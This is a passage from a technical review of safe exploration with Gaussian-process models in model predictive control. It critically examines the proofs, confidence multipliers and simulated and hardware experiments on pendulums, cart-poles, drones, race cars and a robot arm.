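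Readings near the outer edge help most. In a six-step plan, an error at the first step grows by a factor of 1.2 at each of the five later steps, to about 2.5 times its original size, while an error at the last step does not grow. An uncertainty-seeking planner already tends to take readings near the edge, because data are scarce there. The new readings narrow the tube, which moves the edge outward and lets the planner try more inputs.

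Plans with a short horizon gather more information at first, when the tube widens quickly, but longer plans gather more once the model has improved. On the pendulum, Koller and colleagues found that four steps was the best compromise, and they suggest lengthening the horizon when the information gained levels off.

None of this proves that the region grows as far as it could. The solver may miss a return trajectory that exists, and the result about greedy readings does not cover a search restricted to return trajectories. SafeMPC also has no test for whether exploration has finished or stalled.

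### Exploring an unknown environment completely

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) proves completeness for a different problem, in which engineers know how a robot moves but not where it can safely go. A state is safe if an unknown function q is at least zero there. The robot measures q, with noise, at its current state, and a GP fitted to these measurements gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on q. The pessimistic set contains the states where l is at least zero, which are safe with high probability. The optimistic set contains the states where u is at least zero, so any state outside it is almost certainly unsafe.

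A safe state is useful only if the robot can get there and back. Prajapat and colleagues therefore define the reachable returnable set R(S) for any set S and a fixed duration T. It contains every state on a path of duration T that starts and ends in the safe set and stays within S. Their basic algorithm looks for any state in R(pessimistic set) where u − l is at least ε, a tolerance the user chooses. The robot goes there, takes a reading and returns. Exploration ends when no such state is left.

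The number of readings has a limit because each one uses up some of the available information. The gap u − l is at most 2·β·σ, and every reading happens where the gap is at least ε. Adding up the squares over n readings gives

n·ε² ≤ C·β²·γ, with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ²)

If β²·γ grows more slowly than n, as it does for the common kernels on a bounded region, the inequality eventually fails. The largest n that satisfies it, n*, bounds the number of readings. The total time is at most n*·(T + T_c), where T_c is the longest time the robot needs to move between two states of the safe set.

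The bound can be very loose. Suppose the environment consists of 25 unrelated places, with λ = 0.1, β = 3 and ε = 0.1. To bring the gap below 0.1, the robot needs 36 readings at each place, or 900 in all, but the bound is about 271,000. At two seconds per reading, 900 readings take half an hour and 271,000 take about six days.

The completeness theorem compares R(pessimistic set) with what the robot could explore if it knew q. With probability at least 1 − δ, after at most n* readings, R(pessimistic set) contains every state in R({q ≥ ε}), and the robot has never entered a state where q is negative. To prove this by contradiction, suppose exploration has stopped and the robot has missed a state in R({q ≥ ε}). The path to that state must cross the edge of the certified region, where l is zero. But q is at least ε on the whole path, so u is at least ε at the crossing. The gap u − l there is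 at least ε, so the algorithm would have taken another reading instead of stopping.

This argument needs several assumptions:

- The function q has a known RKHS norm bound.
- The robot starts in a safe set where it can stay indefinitely and move between any two states. As the robot learns, this set may grow but never shrink.
- The reachable returnable sets have no degenerate shapes, such as two areas that touch at a single point.
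- The dynamics allow the robot to go right up to the edge of the pessimistic set and come back.

The last assumption excludes some simple machines. A pendulum that can turn only counter-clockwise has to approach an obstacle to learn about it, and by then it can no longer turn back. Cars, wheeled robots and drones usually satisfy the assumption.

The meaning of "complete" also depends on ε and T. If a corridor is safe but q stays below ε in the middle of it, the theorem gives no guarantee about the room beyond it, however large. It also gives no guarantee about a room too far away for a return trip of duration T.

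SageMPC, the faster version of the algorithm, plans its next reading from the robot's current state instead of returning first. This is safe because the robot's dynamics are known and the algorithm keeps the highest lower bound found so far. Certified states therefore stay certified, and the earlier return path remains valid after every update. This gives SageMPC recursive feasibility, which Koller and colleagues could not prove for SafeMPC. Another refinement uses a known limit L on the slope of q. If l is 0.6 at some state and L is 2, every state within a distance of 0.3 is also safe.

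Prajapat and colleagues tested the basic algorithm, SageMPC, and SageMPC with the slope limit on a simulated unicycle robot with five state variables and two inputs. In all 40 runs, four in each of ten random environments, the three variants explored the largest possible region without a violation. SageMPC finished sooner than the basic algorithm, and adding the slope limit made it faster still.

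The runs took place under favourable conditions: q depended only on the robot's position, so the GP had just two inputs, the noise level was only 0.0001, and the slope limit was the true one. Prajapat and colleagues also fixed the multiplier instead of computing it. They set β to 3, but in their notation the multiplier is √β, so the intervals extended only 1.73 standard deviations on each side. The formula in their theorem has the factor 4λ and needs the same correction as SafeMPC's. They also drew q at random from a GP, and for the kernels they used, such a draw almost surely has an infinite RKHS norm. For these reasons, the runs are stronger evidence for the method than for the theorem.

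### Learning dynamics that are still uncertain

The proof for SageMPC relies on the robot reaching the state where it has chosen to take a measurement. If the dynamics are unknown, no controller can guarantee this. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat and colleagues avoid this problem by exploring policies instead of states. A policy is a rule that assigns an input to every state at each of H steps.

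A policy is pessimistically safe if it respects the constraints and ends in the safe set for every function within the GP bounds and every permitted disturbance. The algorithm looks for a pessimistically safe policy that, under at least one of these functions, visits a state where the GP bounds are at least a threshold ε_d apart. It then runs that policy on the real system.

The run yields information whatever happens. If the real system stays close to the predicted path, it passes near the uncertain state and takes a reading there. If it strays, the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the real path, and the readings on that path reduce the uncertainty. For this to work, the planner has to aim for more uncertainty than it needs to find. To be sure of a reading where the width is at least ε_c, it must use

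ε_d = ε_c + L_w · [1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1)] · (ε_c + η)

where L limits the slope of the controlled system, L_w limits the slope of the interval's width, and η is the size of the largest disturbance.

With L = 1.1, L_w = 0.2, ε_c = 0.01 and no disturbance, the threshold ε_d is 0.028 for a five-step policy and 1.27 for a 20-step policy. With the longer policy, the planner would overlook anything with uncertainty below 1.27. The threshold grows exponentially with the horizon unless L + L_w is below 1. Disturbances also set a minimum for it. If η is 0.01 in the five-step case, ε_d stays above 0.018 however small ε_c is.

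The theorem has the same form as the one for known dynamics. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never violates a constraint, and exploration stops after at most n* rounds, where n* is the largest n with

n·ε_c² ≤ C₁·β²·γ, with C₁ = 8H/ln(1 + H/λ²)

The process takes at most n*·H time steps and needs no resets. Afterwards, the pessimistically safe policies include every policy that is safe on the real system with a margin of ε and connected to the ones already known, possibly with a few extra steps added to reach the right starting point. The user chooses ε, subject to a minimum set by the disturbances, and ε determines the two thresholds.

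Small safe steps can reach only policies connected to the starting one through other safe policies. For example, if a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but every policy in between hits it, a drone that knows only the route on the left will never find the route on the right by varying its policy in small safe steps. No algorithm could discover the second route by executing safe policies alone.

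Prajapat and colleagues assume a known norm bound for every state variable and known limits on the slopes. They also need a safe set that the system never leaves under the backup controller, whichever of the plausible functions is true, and within which the system can be steered to any state. They compute β from the readings actually taken, with a formula that lacks the factor 4λ, so it needs no correction.

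### Exploring only what the task needs

Complete exploration produces a model that can be used for any later task, but it can waste a lot of time. A robot that has to cross a room does not need to map every corner. But if it simply heads for the best state already known to be safe, it may stop in front of an obstacle without looking for a way around it.

SageMPC avoids this by comparing two goals. The optimistic goal is the best resting state that the robot could reach and return from if q equalled its upper bound minus the tolerance ε. The pessimistic goal is the best resting state already certified. If the pessimistic goal is at least as good as the optimistic one, the robot goes there and stops exploring. Otherwise, it takes a reading at the certified state closest to the optimistic goal where the gap is still at least ε. This reading helps either to certify a route to the optimistic goal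 or to rule that goal out.

The guarantee concerns average regret, the average difference between the robot's loss and the loss at the best state it could reach with a margin of ε. Exploration takes a limited time, so the total excess loss is limited, and the average falls in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the elapsed time. If exploration lasts 60 seconds with an excess loss of at most 10, the average is at most 1 after ten minutes and 0.1 after 100 minutes. In another 40 simulated runs with random goals, all three variants reached the best safe position, and SageMPC was again ahead of the basic algorithm.

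For unknown dynamics, SageDynX computes the highest reward that any optimistically safe policy could earn under any plausible dynamics function, and a lower bound on the reward of the best certified policy. It stops when the two differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε, because further learning could then hardly improve the result. Until then it searches for informative measurements, preferably close to the optimistic path. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the final policy's reward is within a multiple of ε of that of the best connected policy that is safe with a margin of ε. They also assume for this proof that the model is already accurate inside the safe set. The safety guarantee holds for all time, but the reward guarantee covers only H steps.

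In the worst case, the task requires knowing the dynamics everywhere, and the bound on exploration time is the same as for complete exploration. The saving in a typical case has to be measured by experiment. Prajapat and colleagues simulated a drone with six state variables that had to trace a heart shape, and a racing car with four. Both had two inputs, and each experiment used ten random seeds. They compared SageDynX with a controller that did not learn and with one that explored for 500 steps with the drone, or 1,000 with the car, before starting the task. SageDynX had about a tenth of the cumulative regret of either, measured relative to a controller that knew the dynamics exactly.

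That figure depends partly on the design of the comparison, which counts every step of exploration against the two-stage controller. Prajapat and colleagues chose the length of the exploration stage, and it would matter less on a longer run or over several tasks with the same car. The practical algorithm also checks safety on only a finite sample of functions from the GP, so the limits described earlier apply. It is fast, taking about 32 milliseconds to compute one control sequence for the car on a laptop processor with a graphics card.

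Prajapat and colleagues give a lower limit on the number of readings any algorithm needs by looking at a special case in which the next state depends only on the input. Maximising the reward then means finding the best of many options from noisy trials, and earlier work had established how many trials any method needs to do that. The limit also applies to algorithms that ignore safety, so this part of the requirement comes from learning rather than from caution.

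For the squared-exponential kernel and p state variables, the lower bound grows as (1/ε²)·(ln(1/ε))^(p/2), and SageDynX needs at most about (1/ε²)·(ln(1/ε))^(2p). Prajapat and colleagues describe these bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. But for a six-variable drone and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 98 in the lower bound and about 91 million in the upper bound, which leaves much room to improve either the algorithm or the proof. The gap is larger for the rougher Matérn kernels.

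### When the dynamics are random

SageDynX allows for disturbances only up to a fixed size. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, consider systems with unbounded random noise, such as a drone in turbulent air. No tube of limited width can contain every path of such a system, so they learn probabilities instead.

Their method describes each control by a short list of m numbers, θ, for example the directions in which a vehicle accelerates during successive periods. It runs the system several times with the same θ and estimates the probability that the state is safe at time t. Kernel regression then extends these estimates to other values of θ and t, with confidence intervals like those of a GP. The method next tries the control with the greatest uncertainty among those whose lower confidence bound on safety is at least 1 − ε at every moment,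 where ε is the permitted probability of being unsafe.

The method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues needs no prior model or tube, but the system must be reset between runs. Each run must therefore also end, with high probability, in a region from which someone can return the system to its starting conditions. Brogat-Motte and colleagues assume at least one control known to be safe and one known to permit a reset, as well as bounds on the RKHS norms of the safety and reset probabilities.

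The method's safety condition is a chance constraint applied separately at each moment, which is weaker than δ-safety. Repeated trials also make some violations likely. If ε is 0.1 and the method tries 1,000 controls with 200 runs each, the condition permits 20,000 of the 200,000 runs to be outside the safe region at a given moment.

By the theorem, the uncertainty over all certified controls falls below a chosen level, now written η, after a finite number of controls. If the system's probability densities are smooth enough, this number grows at most as 1/η³. The number of runs needed for each control grows as the cube of the number of controls. At these rates, halving η multiplies the controls by 8, the runs per control by 512 and the total number of runs by about 4,000. Brogat-Motte and colleagues do not analyse how large the certified set becomes, so the theorem does not guarantee complete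 exploration. They note that exploration can stop where the true safety probability is close to the threshold.

The method was tested on a simulated vehicle moving in a plane, with strong noise in one part of a square safe region. Each control was defined by two directions of acceleration, after which a feedback rule steered the vehicle back towards the start. After 1,000 iterations, the mean squared error between the predicted safety of 1,000 controls and estimates from simulation was 0.70 for ε = 0.1, 0.52 for ε = 0.3 and 0.37 for ε = 0.5. Without any safety limit it was 0.002.

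These errors are very large for a probability, since always predicting 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25. They are probably this large because kernel regression falls back to zero far from its data, so the model rates unexplored controls as unsafe even when they are safe. Such errors are cautious, but they also mean that with a strict limit the method had learned little about most of the available controls.

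## What has been shown on pendulums, cart-poles and other small systems

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum in 2018 and added a simulated cart-pole in 2019. The cart-pole has four state variables, twice as many as the pendulum, and one input. Most later tests of related controllers also used small systems, and only a few involved a real machine.

### The pendulum

The 2018 study compared return trajectories of one to five steps. Before exploration began, the GP was given 25 readings from inside the safe set, all with torques chosen by the backup controller. Because that controller is a linear rule, the readings all lie on one plane in the three-dimensional space of angle, velocity and torque. They give no information about errors that are zero on this plane, such as one proportional to the difference between the applied torque and the backup controller's torque.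 The GP therefore has to extrapolate whenever the planner tries a torque the backup controller would not have chosen.

In the first experiment, the program could reset the pendulum to any state before each reading. With one-step return trajectories, the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe set, and the information it gathered soon levelled off. Four-step trajectories covered a larger part of the state space. Five-step trajectories were too cautious because the tube was too wide by the last step.

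In the second experiment, the pendulum ran for 200 steps without resets. Four steps again worked best, with five slightly behind. Koller and colleagues (2019) add that three and four steps were about equally good after 50 iterations, but that four was clearly better by the end. Five steps might well do best in a longer run.

These comparisons measure mutual information, so they show that SafeMPC can reach informative states and that the horizon matters, but they do not show how much the model's predictions improved.

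The pendulum study is a weak test of safety. Koller and colleagues do not report the number of falls, and they set no limits on the state. Taken literally, δ-safety then requires only that the torque stay within its limits, a condition that a falling pendulum also meets. The terminal constraint keeps the pendulum up. Leaving the state unlimited also conflicts with the 2018 paper's assumption that the constraint sets are bounded. With the linear kernel used in the experiment, the information gain over an unbounded region has no finite maximum, so the formula for β would give no usable value.

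### The cart-pole

The cart-pole is a pole hinged to a cart on a rail. The controller pushes the cart with limited force and has to move it from position −2 to 2.6 while keeping the pole up. The rail ends at 3.0, so the cart can overshoot its goal by only 0.4. The pole can lean up to 90 degrees in either direction before it hits the simulated floor.

The GP started with no observations. Each repetition consisted of eight episodes of 50 steps, and the controller updated its model only between episodes. Six repetitions gave 48 rollouts for each setting.

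Koller and colleagues compared SafeMPC with Cautious MPC, an earlier method by Hewing and Zeilinger that enforces chance constraints on an approximate Gaussian prediction. In 48 rollouts at each planning length, Cautious MPC failed 42 times (87.5%) when it planned 5 steps ahead, 5 times (10.4%) at 10 steps and 9 times (18.7%) at 15 steps. SafeMPC never failed when it used two-step return trajectories and performance trajectories of the same three lengths.

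SafeMPC's safety came with worse performance when the performance trajectory was short. In the last episode, its cost was over 1,000 with a trajectory of 5 steps, 661 with 10 and 163 with 15. Cautious MPC had costs of 282, 164 and 153, averaged over its successful rollouts only. The figure of 282 is an average of at most six rollouts.

The cost is the squared distance to the goal, summed over the episode. According to the paper, each term is also multiplied by 0.1, but then a cart that never moved would have a cost of about 108, lower than that of every controller in the comparison. The reported figures probably leave this factor out. Without it, a cart that never moved would have a cost of about 1,079, so SafeMPC with a 5-step performance trajectory may have stayed safe by hardly leaving the start. With a 15-step trajectory, SafeMPC does much better. Its cost of 163 is only 7% more than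 Cautious MPC's at the same length, and is about what a cart would have if it waited at the start for eight steps and was then at the goal.

The lecture slides *Safe and Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Krause, 2021) show the same comparison as a bar chart but mislabel the planning lengths 5, 10 and 15 as episodes. The failures at each length come from all eight episodes, but the labels would lead a reader to conclude that Cautious MPC learned to avoid most crashes with experience.

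Koller and colleagues give two explanations for the failures of Cautious MPC. With 5 steps, its predictions end too early to show that an action will cause a crash later. With 15 steps, the solver often has trouble finding a feasible plan, and the method has no fallback. Part of SafeMPC's advantage may therefore come simply from having a fallback. The comparison did not include a version of Cautious MPC with the same backup controller, which would have separated this effect from that of the ellipsoidal tubes.

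A longer return trajectory did not clearly help in this task. With one or two steps, the cost fell fairly steadily from episode to episode, but with three or four it fluctuated. Koller and colleagues suspect that longer return trajectories permit more aggressive manoeuvres, after which the system switches to its safety plan more often and then has to recover. Without a performance trajectory, the controller found no reasonable strategy at any horizon.

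### How much 48 rollouts without a failure can show

If the 48 rollouts were independent and each failed with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)⁴⁸. This is below 5% when p is greater than about 6%, so the data would rule out failure rates above about 6% at 95% confidence, but would not distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 0.001%.

But the eight episodes of a repetition share one learned model, so only the six repetitions are independent. Six repetitions without a failure rule out only failure rates above 39% per repetition. The repetition is also the right unit for checking δ-safety, and checking a δ of 0.05 would take 59 repetitions without a failure.

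Pooling the three planning lengths gives 18 repetitions and lowers the limit to about 15%. This is generous, because it includes the runs in which the cart may hardly have moved.

The difference from Cautious MPC is clear at 5 steps, with 42 failures against none, but less certain at 10 steps, with 5 against none. If both methods had the same failure rate and all rollouts were independent, all five failures would come from the same method about 6% of the time. Dependence between episodes further weakens this evidence. The rise from 5 to 9 failures between 10 and 15 steps could easily be chance.

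Repeating the same experiment more times would narrow these limits but would not test the assumptions. Every repetition used the same cart and pole, the same kernel, and a backup controller designed with the true dynamics. A harder test would vary the masses and friction and include systems whose model error the kernel describes badly.

### A GP whose cost does not grow with the data

An ordinary GP becomes slower with every reading, because adding one to N existing readings takes on the order of N² operations and each step of fitting the kernel takes on the order of N³. Koller and colleagues therefore used at most 150 readings, selecting the most informative ones by their variance. Maiworm and colleagues also limit the number of readings, and they update the stored matrix factors recursively instead of recomputing them. They note that a GP with few readings may not be accurate throughout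 the operating region. Discarding readings also departs from the lemma behind β, which describes a GP that uses all of them.

Many faster approximations exist, but according to Jagdt and colleagues none had an error bound that holds for all inputs at once, which SafeMPC needs. One common family summarises the data through a small set of artificial points called inducing points, and it had bounds only for single inputs.

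Jagdt and colleagues propose an approximation with such a bound, the deterministic trigonometric feature GP (DTF-GP). It relies on the classical result that a kernel depending only on the difference between two inputs is a weighted mixture of waves. The DTF-GP keeps a finite number of these waves, with frequencies on a regular grid. For a one-dimensional input and a period P, the frequencies are 1/P, 2/P, 3/P and so on, and each contributes a cosine and a sine. Q frequencies and a constant give M = 2Q + 1 features.

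Each frequency has a weight that determines how strongly it can appear in the learned function. For the squared-exponential kernel, the weights fall off like a bell curve as the frequency rises, so the method keeps the waves with the lowest frequencies, after scaling frequency by the length-scale in each direction. If φ(z) is the list of weighted features at input z, the approximate kernel is φ(z)ᵀφ(z′).

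Learning g now means estimating M coefficients. Let Φ be the table of features at all the readings, with one row for each, let y be the list of readings, and let s be the noise level entered in the formulas. With V = ΦᵀΦ + s²I, the mean and variance are

μ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ V⁻¹ Φᵀy

σ²(z) = s² · φ(z)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(z)

The matrix V is always M by M. A new reading adds one term to it, and updating its factors takes on the order of M² operations, however many readings came before. With 20 frequencies, M is 41, so the ten-thousandth reading takes roughly 1,700 operations, compared with about 100 million for an ordinary GP. Jagdt and colleagues list the number of operations for a prediction as proportional to M instead of N. This is right for the mean, but SafeMPC also needs the standard deviation, which by the usual formulas takes on the order of M² operations with this method and N² with an ordinary GP.

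### The bound for the approximate GP

The new error bound has to cover the waves that the DTF-GP leaves out. Let Pg be the part of g that the remaining waves can represent, and let ε be an upper limit on the difference between g and Pg at any input. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every input and after every number of readings,

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ ε + β·σ(z)

β = B + (R/s)·√(2·ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + ΦᵀΦ/s²)) + √N·ε/s

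where R again limits the real noise. The first two terms of β match those in the formula for an ordinary GP. The last one is a simple upper limit on a longer expression in the paper. It covers the fact that every reading contains a little of the missing waves, which the regression cannot explain.

Jagdt and colleagues also show how to calculate ε. It is at most 2B times the square root of the total weight of the discarded frequencies, and they bound that total with a one-dimensional integral that a computer can evaluate. An engineer can therefore choose ε and then keep enough waves to achieve it.

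In the pendulum experiment, ε was one hundredth of the noise level. With 400 readings, the last term of β is then at most 20 · 0.01 = 0.2, which is negligible next to a B of 20. With a million readings, the same ε would allow the term to reach 10. Keeping the bound tight as data accumulate therefore requires a smaller ε and a slowly growing number of waves. The computation per reading is constant only if the set of waves is fixed.

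The assumption about g also changes slightly. Sums of these waves repeat after one period, so the theorem assumes that g belongs to a family of periodic functions. Jagdt and colleagues make the period P longer than the operating region and show, for one input, that the resulting error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(P − L)²/(2ℓ²)), where L is the length of the region and ℓ the length-scale. They set P = 1.2L. If ℓ is a twentieth of L, this factor is about 0.0003, but if ℓ is a tenth of L, it is 0.14. Whether this error is negligible therefore depends on how smooth g is, and the calculated ε does not include it.

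Jagdt and colleagues first checked the bound on a function of one variable, using 200 noisy readings and 100 random repetitions. The bound was wider than the ordinary GP's when they kept few frequencies and approached it as they kept more. They had constructed the test function, so they took the norm bound from the function itself.

### SafeMPC with a computed multiplier

The DTF-GP then replaced the ordinary GP in SafeMPC on another simulated pendulum, this one without friction. The real mass was 0.150 kg and the prior model's was 0.149 kg. At full torque, this difference in mass changes the predicted velocity by about 0.009 radians per second in a time step of 0.05 seconds. The prior model also approximates the sine with a straight line, which causes an error of 0.007 at a lean of 20 degrees and 0.30 at about 72 degrees, the edge of the operating region. At large angles, the GP therefore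 had to learn almost nothing except the shape of the sine, which a textbook pendulum model already includes.

Jagdt and colleagues estimated offline that B is 20. Because B is the first term of β, their multiplier stays above 20 whatever the data, while Koller and colleagues fixed theirs at 2. For δ = 0.05, the noise term raises β to 22.4 before the first reading. A multiplier this large leaves room for exploration only if the GP's standard deviations are very small.

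They were small in this test because the measurements were very accurate, with a noise level of 0.0005 radians per second for the velocity. If the kernel has a variance of 1, one such reading gives a standard deviation of 0.0005 at that input and a β of about 24.6. The interval is then ±0.012 radians per second, which is still wider than the model error at 20 degrees. With a noise level of 0.05, the same interval would require 10,000 readings at that input. A large B therefore requires large data sets, and Jagdt and colleagues recommend their method for such cases.

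They compared the two GPs in two settings. In the first, the pendulum ran without resets and the controller planned four steps ahead, with 50 random seeds. Exploration with the DTF-GP gathered about as much information as with the ordinary GP, whatever the size of the initial data set. In the plotted runs, which began with 400 readings, the pendulum stayed within the permitted region with both GPs. If the 50 runs are independent, this rules out failure rates above about 6%, which is below the 10% that their guarantee allows for the pendulum's two state variables.

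But the controller did not learn during these runs. Jagdt and colleagues trained each GP once, on readings from the safe set, and kept it fixed during exploration. They updated the model only in the second setting, which they used to measure computing time. There, resets were allowed and the controller planned two steps ahead. The task also left room for error, because with the printed values the motor could hold the pendulum still at any angle. The same is true of the values printed by Koller and colleagues.

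Computing times, averaged over 100 seeds, agree with the theory. The time per step rose with the number of initial readings for the ordinary GP but hardly changed for the DTF-GP. The DTF-GP's time varied more between runs because the fitted length-scales determine how many waves it needs. An ordinary GP remains a sensible choice for small data sets.

### Race cars, drones and a robot arm

Experiments on real machines have mostly tested whether a learned model can improve control at the required speed. When Maiworm and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, they found very few studies that combined MPC with a GP updated during operation, because the computations usually took too long. One of the exceptions involved controlling a process with a time constant of hours.

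*Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a controller for a much faster system, a miniature race car. The controller learns while the car is driving, and was tested in simulation and on hardware. The experimenters shifted the neutral position of the steering during the run to make the prior model wrong in a repeatable way. The GP takes time as an input along with the car's state, so it can track the change, and it summarises the data with 80 inducing points. The model's time step is a thirtieth of a second.

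This experiment covers a situation that SafeMPC's proof excludes. SafeMPC assumes that g never changes, so if the steering offset drifted, its old readings would become misleading while the intervals stayed narrow. However, the race car's planner uses the zero-order method, which relies on a Gaussian approximation and gives no worst-case tube. A fast lap is evidence that the GP tracks the steering error, but we can infer little from it about the chance of leaving the track.

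Two recent studies used the Crazyflie 2.1, a very small drone. Badakis, Lazar and Tóth (2026), in *Efficient sparse GP-MPC with accurate mean and variance propagation*, turn the planning problem into a series of quadratic programs, which a computer can solve quickly. They predict both the mean and the variance of the drone's future state, though the predicted variance is only an estimate. They report that this makes the controller much less conservative than earlier GP controllers.

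The other drone controller uses differential flatness, a property that lets a planner calculate a drone's full state and inputs from a few quantities and their rates of change. In the experiments of *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026), a laptop ran the controller 50 times a second while a motion-capture system tracked the drone. The drone stayed within its constraint on the hardware task. However, the controller's GPs were trained only on simulated flights, and the experimenters left training on real data to future work. Any error bound for these GPs would describe the simulator and apply to the real drone only if the two behaved alike.

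A GP can also do the planning. *Real-time Gaussian Process based Approximate Model Predictive Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) trains a GP to imitate the inputs that an MPC controller would choose, so a small car does not need to solve an optimisation problem while driving. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the GP was more than five times as fast as a standard MPC solver, with comparable driving. The GP's uncertainty is about what the MPC controller would do, not how the car will move. The paper lists using this uncertainty for safety as future work.

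Robot arms are larger systems. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) cites work on safe force and motion control in robotics that combines machine learning with MPC. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports a hardware trial on a seven-joint arm with a 6.8 kg load. The controller planned 0.6 seconds ahead, 20 times a second, and gave its solver at most 0.04 seconds for each plan. For safety, it relied on a function that rates how safely the arm can continue from each state, not on a tube around GP predictions.

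The arm trial also shows why differences in safety can be hard to measure on hardware. To protect people and equipment, the experimenters tightened the joint velocity limits and heavily penalised rapid movements. The three methods they compared then stayed at similar distances from the obstacle, which they attribute to the slower motion. Such precautions are sensible, but they remove many of the situations where a safety method would matter.

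### The studies side by side

The table compares the main tests, including several from earlier sections. The column on the proved bound refers to the controller actually run, since a paper can prove a bound and then use a simpler setting in its experiments.

| Study | System | States, inputs | Tested in | Proved bound used as run? | Solve time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koller and colleagues, 2018 | Pendulum | 2, 1 | Simulation | No, β fixed at 2 | Not reported | No count reported |
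| Koller and colleagues, 2019 | Cart-pole | 4, 1 | Simulation | No, β fixed at 2 | Not reported | 0 in 48 rollouts at each planning length |
| Wabersich and colleagues, 2019 | Car | 6, 2 | Simulation | No, linear method on a nonlinear car | – | None with the filter |
| Prajapat and colleagues, 2024 (SageMPC) | Unicycle robot | 5, 2 | Simulation | No, multiplier fixed | – | 0 in 40 runs |
| Prajapat and colleagues, 2025 (SageDynX) | Racing car | 4, 2 | Simulation | No, finite sample of functions | About 32 ms | – |
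| Dubied and colleagues, 2025 | Planar quadrotor | 6, 2 | Simulation | No, β assumed to be 3 | 51 ms per iteration, 89 ms with learning | – |
| Jagdt and colleagues, 2026 | Pendulum | 2, 1 | Simulation | Yes, with B estimated from noise-free samples | Shown only as a graph | None in 50 plotted runs |
| *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* | Miniature race car | – | Simulation and hardware | No, Gaussian approximation | Model time step of 33 ms | – |
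| *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* | Small drone | – | Simulation and hardware | No, GPs trained on simulated flights | Runs at 50 Hz | None in the constrained hardware task |
| *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* | Robot arm | 7 joints | Simulation and hardware | No GP bound | At most 40 ms | – |

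Only one of these experiments, a simulation, used the proved GP bound. The hardware trials show that MPC with a learned model can run on small machines at tens of steps per second. The simulations show that a planner can find return trajectories with a GP model, and that requiring these trajectories, with a fallback, was associated with fewer crashes. Neither kind of experiment shows that a real machine could explore usefully with a multiplier as large as the theorem requires.

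Experimenters could use each run to test the bounds, as well as to see whether the machine crashed. Before every step, the GP gives an interval for the next state, and the next measurement shows, up to measurement noise, whether the interval was wide enough. One repetition of the cart-pole experiment has 400 steps and four state variables, so it provides 1,600 such checks. If the bound holds, every true value lies inside its interval, so even one miss too large for the noise to explain would suggest that β is too small or the kernel is wrong. The check also works on a real machine and doesn't require knowing B. However, it covers only the inputs the controller applied, and the planner also relies on the bound at states the machine has never visited.

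## Why each added dimension makes the guarantee harder

The safety theorem of Koller and colleagues holds for any number of state variables and inputs, but meeting its premises in higher dimensions takes more data, wider margins and more computation. Three systems illustrate the increase: the pendulum with d = 3, the cart-pole with d = 5, and a drone with d = 16. The drone has twelve state variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation) and four rotor inputs, twice as many of each as the planar quadrotor of Dubied and colleagues.

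### How many readings a model needs

Ten readings along each axis make a grid of 10³ points for the pendulum, 10⁵ for the cart-pole and 10¹⁶ for the drone. At ten readings a second, measuring every point would take 100 seconds, 2.8 hours and about 32 million years, respectively.

A grid is only one way to place readings, and for a simple function it is wasteful. If the drone's model error g were linear, 17 noise-free readings would determine it, and a quadratic error would take 153. But g may also have a bump between the readings, and no method can rule that out without enough of them. Under a Matérn kernel, whose parameter ν sets how smooth the functions are, a bump of width w and norm B has a height of roughly B·w^ν. A region with sides of length 1 has room for about w^(−d) such bumps. To exclude every bump higher than ε, a learner therefore needs at least about

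(B/ε)^(d/ν)

readings, ignoring constants. With ν = 5/2 and ε = B/10, that is 16 for the pendulum, 100 for the cart-pole and 2.5 million for the drone. For the much rougher functions with ν = 1/2, the drone's figure is 10³².

This limit applies to any method that must bound g everywhere using only readings and a norm bound. It restricts how much of the state space a controller can certify, but a controller can still be safe without readings from the whole space. For example, a drone that only hovers needs no readings from fast flight.

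### How information gain grows

The confidence multiplier β contains the information gain γ, and γ depends on d through a similar count. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, split the kernel into two parts. A grid with M points per axis, about M^d in all, determines the first part, and the second is a remainder of size ε_M. The number of independent features that n readings can distinguish from noise is then at most about

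M^d + (n/λ²)·ε_M²

where λ is the noise level. For a Matérn kernel, the remainder shrinks as M^(−ν). The two terms balance when M is about n^(1/(2ν+d)), which gives

γ ≈ n^(d/(2ν+d))

With ν = 5/2, a million readings and all constants set to one, the balance is at 5.6 grid points per axis for the pendulum, 4 for the cart-pole and 1.9 for the drone. The information gain is about 180 for the pendulum, 1,000 for the cart-pole and 37,000 for the drone.

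For the squared-exponential kernel, the remainder shrinks so fast that M only has to grow like log n/log log n, and the gain grows like (log n)^(d+1)/(log log n)^d. *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026) had already improved the older limit of (log n)^(d+1) by the factor (log log n)^d. Janz and colleagues prove that the Matérn and squared-exponential rates are both exact up to constant factors.

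A limit that grows only as a power of log n is still a problem in 16 dimensions. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) obtains the (log n)^(d+1) limit for any kernel whose m-th component has weight at most about exp(−c·m^(1/d)). For the millionth component, m^(1/d) is 100 in three dimensions but only 2.4 in 16, so a learner of the drone's dynamics cannot neglect even the millionth component.

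These rates assume a bounded region. In an unbounded region, readings could be spaced ever further apart, so each would provide its full information and γ would grow in proportion to n. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) deals with this by using a region whose radius grows only as √(d·log T) over T steps.

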